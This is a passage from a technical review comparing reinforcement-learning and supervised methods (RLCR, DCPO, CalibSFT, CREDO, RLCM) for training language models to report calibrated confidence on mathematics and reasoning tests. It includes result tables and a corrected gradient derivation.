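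The two groups used different models and data. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and had it analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. They asked for the number straight after the answer, so they tested RLCR's reward without the uncertainty analysis.

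AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so the difference between GRPO and RLCR is about two problems. AIME 2024 was the worst of the five tests for RLCR, which was more accurate than GRPO on MATH-500 and on two sets from the AMC, an easier American competition. Across all five tests, RLCR averaged 56.5% and GRPO 57.4%. GRPO averaged 60.4% when it wasn't asked to state its confidence, presumably because it had not been trained to do so. RLCR therefore lost about one or four points of accuracy on average, depending on which GRPO figure is used. With the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR lost 4.5 points and DCPO lost none.

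Two other groups have since trained Qwen3-8B with all three methods on DeepScaleR problems. The table gives percent accuracy for correctness-only training, RLCR and DCPO, in that order.

| Study | Before training, AIME 2024 | After training, AIME 2024 | After training, all mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 26 | 40.0 / 32.8 / 41.6 | 57.4 / 56.5 / 60.8 |
| Fan and colleagues | 24 | 61.0 / 56.4 / 62.4 | 70.6 / 68.2 / 72.2 |
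| Wang and colleagues | 48 | 52.9 / 59.5 / 57.9 | 64.2 / 65.3 / 64.7 |

DCPO did at least as well as correctness-only training in every comparison. RLCR lowered accuracy in two studies and raised it in the third, by Wang and colleagues. Before training, Wang and colleagues' model solved about twice as many AIME problems as the models in the other two studies. They probably had its thinking mode on, while Fan and colleagues probably had it off. RLCR may therefore reduce accuracy less when the model already reasons at length, though the studies also differ in other ways.

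DCPO's confidence wasn't consistently better than RLCR's. In Ma and colleagues' results, the two had nearly the same average ECE (0.128 for DCPO and 0.139 for RLCR), but DCPO had a much higher AUROC on the hardest tests. In Fan and colleagues' results, DCPO had a worse ECE on both mathematics (0.217 against 0.159) and programming (0.153 against 0.075). In Wang and colleagues' mathematics results, DCPO had a slightly better ECE but a lower AUROC (0.78 against 0.82).

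Another approach is to train a model for correctness first and then train only its confidence. Wang and colleagues did this, using Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method for the confidence training. On eight general reasoning tests not covered by the mathematics training, the resulting ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.31 for RLCR and 0.32 for DCPO. Accuracy was about the same for all three.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

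Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect RLCR to reduce accuracy. Accuracy and calibration each have a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights improves that goal fastest. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, so progress on one goal undoes progress on the other.

Take one question. Let $t$ be the model's accuracy on it and $c$ its average confidence, and let the calibration goal be to reduce $(c-t)^2$. Ma and colleagues measure how far two gradients agree by an inner product, which is negative when they conflict. Under their assumptions, it equals

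$$-2(c-t)\,\text{Cov}(a,q).$$

An overconfident model has $c > t$. If its right answers tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the whole expression is negative. Intuitively, lowering average confidence makes high-confidence responses less likely, and those responses are right more often.

But $t$ is the model's own accuracy, and it changes as the weights change. The derivation includes the effect of the weights on $c$ and leaves out their effect on $t$. With both included, the inner product becomes

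$$2(c-t)\,[\text{Var}(a) - \text{Cov}(a,q)].$$

The bracket can't be negative, because the variance of $a$ is $t(1-t)$ and the covariance is $t(1-t)$ multiplied by the difference between average confidence on right and wrong answers, which is at most 1. So the two gradients never conflict for an overconfident model. This makes sense because such a model can also close the gap between confidence and accuracy by getting more answers right.

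The original result could still hold if training fixed the target, for example at the group's success rate, and let the confidence penalty apply to the answer's tokens. But RLCR's penalty depends on whether each answer is right. It strengthens the incentive to be right when the model states more than 50% confidence and weakens it when the model states less. RLCR can therefore work against accuracy on answers the model doubts, but not on those it is overconfident about. This would fit the results of Ma and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues, where most of RLCR's losses were on AIME problems. It doesn't fit the results of Wang and colleagues, where RLCR did best on AIME 2024.

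Ma and colleagues got more direct evidence for separation by removing it from DCPO. Average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Part of the drop in accuracy could be chance. Accuracy also varied between 58.7% and 61.1% when they changed just $\lambda$, which affects only the reward for the confidence tokens. Either runs differ that much by chance, or training the confidence tokens changes the answers through shared weights.

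### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Separate rewards don't help much if the model only writes a few high confidence values. Wang and colleagues' supervised stage, CalibSFT, first trains the model on the whole range of values, with examples drawn from about 37,000 mathematics questions. Each confidence target is halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome.

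The equal weighting guarantees that every right answer has a higher target than every wrong one. A right answer to a question the model solves 2% of the time gets a target of 0.51, while a wrong answer to one it solves 98% of the time gets 0.49. With more weight on the success rate, some wrong answers to easy questions would get higher targets than right answers to hard ones.

In the raw data, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. The researchers therefore drew 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The training loss averages two parts separately:

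$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning and answer}}^{\text{right responses only}} + \tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{all responses}}$$

Without the separate averages, the many reasoning tokens would outweigh the few confidence tokens. In a version that learned from the reasoning in all responses, separate averaging lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.28 to 0.17.

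The table shows the results of CalibSFT alone and as preparation for RLCR. The familiar tests are eight sets of mathematics problems, and the unfamiliar ones are the eight tests of general reasoning.

| Training | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: ECE | Familiar: AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
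| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

RLCR alone raised AUROC on the mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82, but did not raise it on the training questions. The training batches mostly kept questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The tests also contain very easy and very hard questions, which are simpler to tell apart.

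On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT alone made the confidence less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. CalibSFT followed by RLCR gave the best result, but it improved on RLCR alone much more in ECE than in AUROC. It also made the confidence values more varied, with the three most common making up 10% of responses, compared with 66% after RLCR alone.

Calibration and informativeness didn't always improve together. On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, DCPO alone had an ECE of only 0.02, because its confidence stayed close to its overall accuracy of 83%. Running CalibSFT first raised the ECE to 0.14 but also raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76, so the second model would be more useful to someone trying to find the errors.

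It is less clear that the wider range caused the improvements, because CalibSFT also gives the model extra training on its own correct solutions and on thousands of examples showing which responses failed. Wang and colleagues compared balanced sampling with training on the raw, unbalanced targets. The unbalanced model put about three quarters of its confidence values at the extremes, compared with 14% for the balanced one, yet it had a slightly better AUROC (0.82 against 0.80) and Brier score. However, they compared the models before reinforcement learning, the stage where the wider range is supposed to help. Running RLCR from both models would test the explanation directly.

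### Reading a probability instead of a written number

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan and colleagues object to having the model write its confidence as a number. A written number is one random draw from the numbers the model might have written, and a reward can score only that draw. If the model writes "90%" and the target is 40%, the reward is low but doesn't show whether the number should go up or down.

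Their method, CREDO, adds two new tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence ($H$) and one for low ($L$). The model writes an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then one of these tokens. The confidence is the relative probability of the two at that position:

$$c = \frac{p_H}{p_H + p_L}$$

If the model gives $H$ a probability of 0.6 and $L$ 0.2, the confidence $c$ is 0.75. Since $c$ is a smooth function of the weights, training can reduce $(c-t)^2$ directly, and the derivative $2(c-t)$ gives the direction and size of the correction. The target $t$ is the same mixture of outcome and group success rate as in DCPO, but here the gap between $c$ and $t$ is squared. Ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the analysis, with separate rewards.

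CREDO also uses the confidence to improve the answers. It gives more weight to responses whose outcome was a surprise, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success:

$$w_i = 1 + \kappa\,\bigl(|a_i - c_i| - \text{group average of } |a - c|\bigr)$$

The weight $w_i$ multiplies the advantage of the answer tokens, within fixed limits. In a single run without this weighting, accuracy was 72.1% on mathematics instead of 75.3%, and 57.2% on programming instead of 61.4%.

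Over three runs on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.2% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.93. Correctness-only training reached 70.6% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.78. CREDO's calibration carried over to a new domain. When Fan and colleagues trained on programming and tested on mathematics, CREDO's ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for RLCR and 0.34 for correctness-only training.

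A good part of this information was already present in models trained in other ways. Without retraining these models, Fan and colleagues replaced each written confidence number with the probability-weighted average of the digits the model might have written. This raised the AUROC of the correctness-only model from 0.78 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.83 on programming, but hardly changed its ECE on mathematics. The probabilities the model assigned to the possible numbers ranked its answers fairly well, but sampling a single number lost much of that information.

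Another comparison raises the question of how much reinforcement learning needs to include confidence. A separate small predictor, attached to a correctness-only model and trained to say whether each answer was right, had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902 on mathematics, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO in the run with the same random seed. CREDO's advantage was larger on programming, where its ECE was 0.05 against the predictor's 0.13. CREDO was also more accurate in both domains.

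Leaving out the written analysis had little effect on mathematics ECE (0.096) but lowered AUROC from 0.933 to 0.902. Accuracy also fell, from 75.3% to 70.9%, which is more surprising because the model writes its analysis after its answer and can't revise it, so the analysis can't have corrected anything at test time. If the drop in accuracy is more than chance, practice in criticizing solutions must have changed how the model solved problems.

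In CREDO, the model's text contains only a marker for high or low confidence. Software has to calculate the percentage from token probabilities and display it, so the figure isn't stated confidence in the strict sense. A company running its own model can do this easily, but outside users can't when the company withholds the probabilities.

### Confidence during the reasoning

All the methods so far train a confidence that comes after the answer. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a confidence signal that runs through the chain of thought. They applied their method, reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM), to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate long chains of thought.

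They cut each chain at several points and made the model answer from there several times. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that point. A small neural-network probe learned to predict this share from the model's activations. The probe's output $C_b$ at cut $b$ serves as the confidence. The model then earned a bonus for chains in which the probe gave higher confidence at the promising points (at least half the answers right) than at the others:

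$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\text{mean } C_b \text{ at promising points} - \text{mean } C_b \text{ at the others}\bigr)$$

The reward for the answer is 1 or −1. Suppose the probe gives 0.3 and 0.4 at two unpromising points and 0.6 and 0.9 at two promising ones. The margin is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it adds 0.04 to the reward.

The model can't get the bonus for a wider margin simply by exaggerating, because it doesn't choose the probe's output. The probe is trained separately on a proper scoring rule, and its errors don't change the model's weights. The model can get the bonus only by reasoning in a way that allows the probe to distinguish good progress from bad.

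On five mathematics tests, accuracy was 61.8% for RLCM, 62.1% for correctness-only GRPO and 61.0% for RLCR. RLCR's small loss of accuracy fits the idea that it does less harm to models that already reason at length. Average ECE was 0.091 for RLCM and 0.189 for RLCR, but RLCM's confidence came from a probe, while RLCR's was a number the model wrote. A probe on the GRPO model had an ECE of 0.130, so more than half of the difference might come simply from using a probe.

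When the researchers held the probe constant and varied the reward, supervising the intermediate points improved calibration the most. On AIME 2024, a squared penalty on the final confidence alone gave an ECE of 0.224. Applying the same kind of penalty along the chain reduced it to 0.064, and the margin reward reduced it slightly further, to 0.061. The margin reward helped more on AIME 2025, where ECE was 0.317 with the penalty on final confidence alone, 0.171 with the penalty along the chain, and 0.123 with the margin reward.

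The probe's confidence also helped combine several attempts at the same problem. With RLCM, weighting each answer by its confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% under simple majority voting to 74.8%. The gain was 0.4 points for GRPO, while weighting by RLCR's written confidence scores slightly lowered accuracy.

RLCM stayed well calibrated on programming questions (ECE 0.05) and science questions (0.04), but less so on logic questions (0.15). RLCR's accuracy on GPQA, the science test, was 17.3%, below the 25% or so that random guessing among the four options would give. The model was probably failing to give answers in the expected form, as Damani and colleagues' model had done after its supervised warm-up.

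On AIME 2025, correctness-only training greatly reduced the number of self-corrections, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", relative to the length of the chains. RLCM kept this rate near its original level without rewarding self-corrections. When Yoon and colleagues removed alternatives and backtracking from chains, stated confidence became less accurate. Correctness-only training could harm stated confidence in the same way if it removes such passages, but the RLCM experiments can't confirm this because they measured the probe's confidence rather than stated confidence.

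### Training towards the model's own agreement

These methods all need an answer key. Training a model to state how consistently it gives an answer requires only the model's own samples, and aims at faithful confidence. The two targets can differ widely. Suppose a model answers "1961" in nine runs out of ten and "1958" in the other, and 1958 is right. The agreement target for "1961" is 90%, while CalibSFT's target is 5%. A model trained on the agreement target would honestly report 90% confidence in a wrong answer.

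In their study of CalibSFT, Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of target in otherwise similar supervised training, including two that came from the model's own uncertainty. The results are averages over the eight mathematics tests.

| Confidence target | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the question | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Probability of the response's tokens | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Similarity to the model's other responses | 0.58 | 0.39 |
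| Another model's rating of the response | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Success rate mixed with the outcome | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The targets based on correctness had the best Brier scores, as expected, since the test measured correctness. The similarity targets did poorly, but this is weak evidence about training on agreement. Following the original method, the researchers trained the similarity version only on right responses, and for half as many steps as the others. They also grouped responses by the similarity of their whole text, so two different derivations of the same answer could count as disagreement. About two thirds of the similarity targets were 0.5 or lower, even though every training response was right. Nobody measured whether the trained models reported their own uncertainty more faithfully, which is the main reason to train on agreement.

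*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a preregistered attempt to train a model to state how consistent its answers are. The original method failed, but a modified version worked. The failure is informative because the researchers had committed to the test in advance. They changed the method after seeing the first result, so the modified version needs a new test.

### Results side by side

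In the table below, each arrow goes from the result of correctness-only training to the result of the named method in the same study. The tests and starting models differ between studies, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The figures for DCPO on unfamiliar tasks come from Wang and colleagues' replication. For CalibSFT and CREDO, whether thinking was on was inferred from the untrained models' accuracy. RLCM is the only method whose developers started from a model that always thinks at length, and RLCM takes confidence from a probe instead of the model's words.

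| Method | What the confidence learns to match | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks | Reasoning in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR (HotpotQA) | Outcome of each answer | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | ECE 0.46 → 0.21, AUROC 0.50 → 0.68 | Short, about 250 tokens |
| DCPO (mathematics) | Outcome mixed with group success rate | 57.4% → 60.8% | 0.37 → 0.13 | 0.53 → 0.91 on three of five tests | ECE 0.52 → 0.32, AUROC 0.64 → 0.68 | Thinking off, about 1,300 tokens |
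| CalibSFT, then RLCR (mathematics) | Outcome mixed with success rate, then outcome | 64.2% → 67.2% | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.73 → 0.86 | ECE 0.52 → 0.18, AUROC 0.64 → 0.71 | Thinking probably on, up to 8,192 tokens |
| CREDO (mathematics) | Outcome mixed with group success rate | 70.6% → 75.2% | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.93 | From programming to mathematics: ECE 0.34 → 0.12, AUROC 0.73 → 0.86 | Thinking probably off, up to 8,192 tokens |
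| RLCM (mathematics) | Success rate from each point in the chain | 62.1% → 61.8% | 0.13 → 0.09 | – | ECE 0.11 → 0.08 | Long-thinking model |
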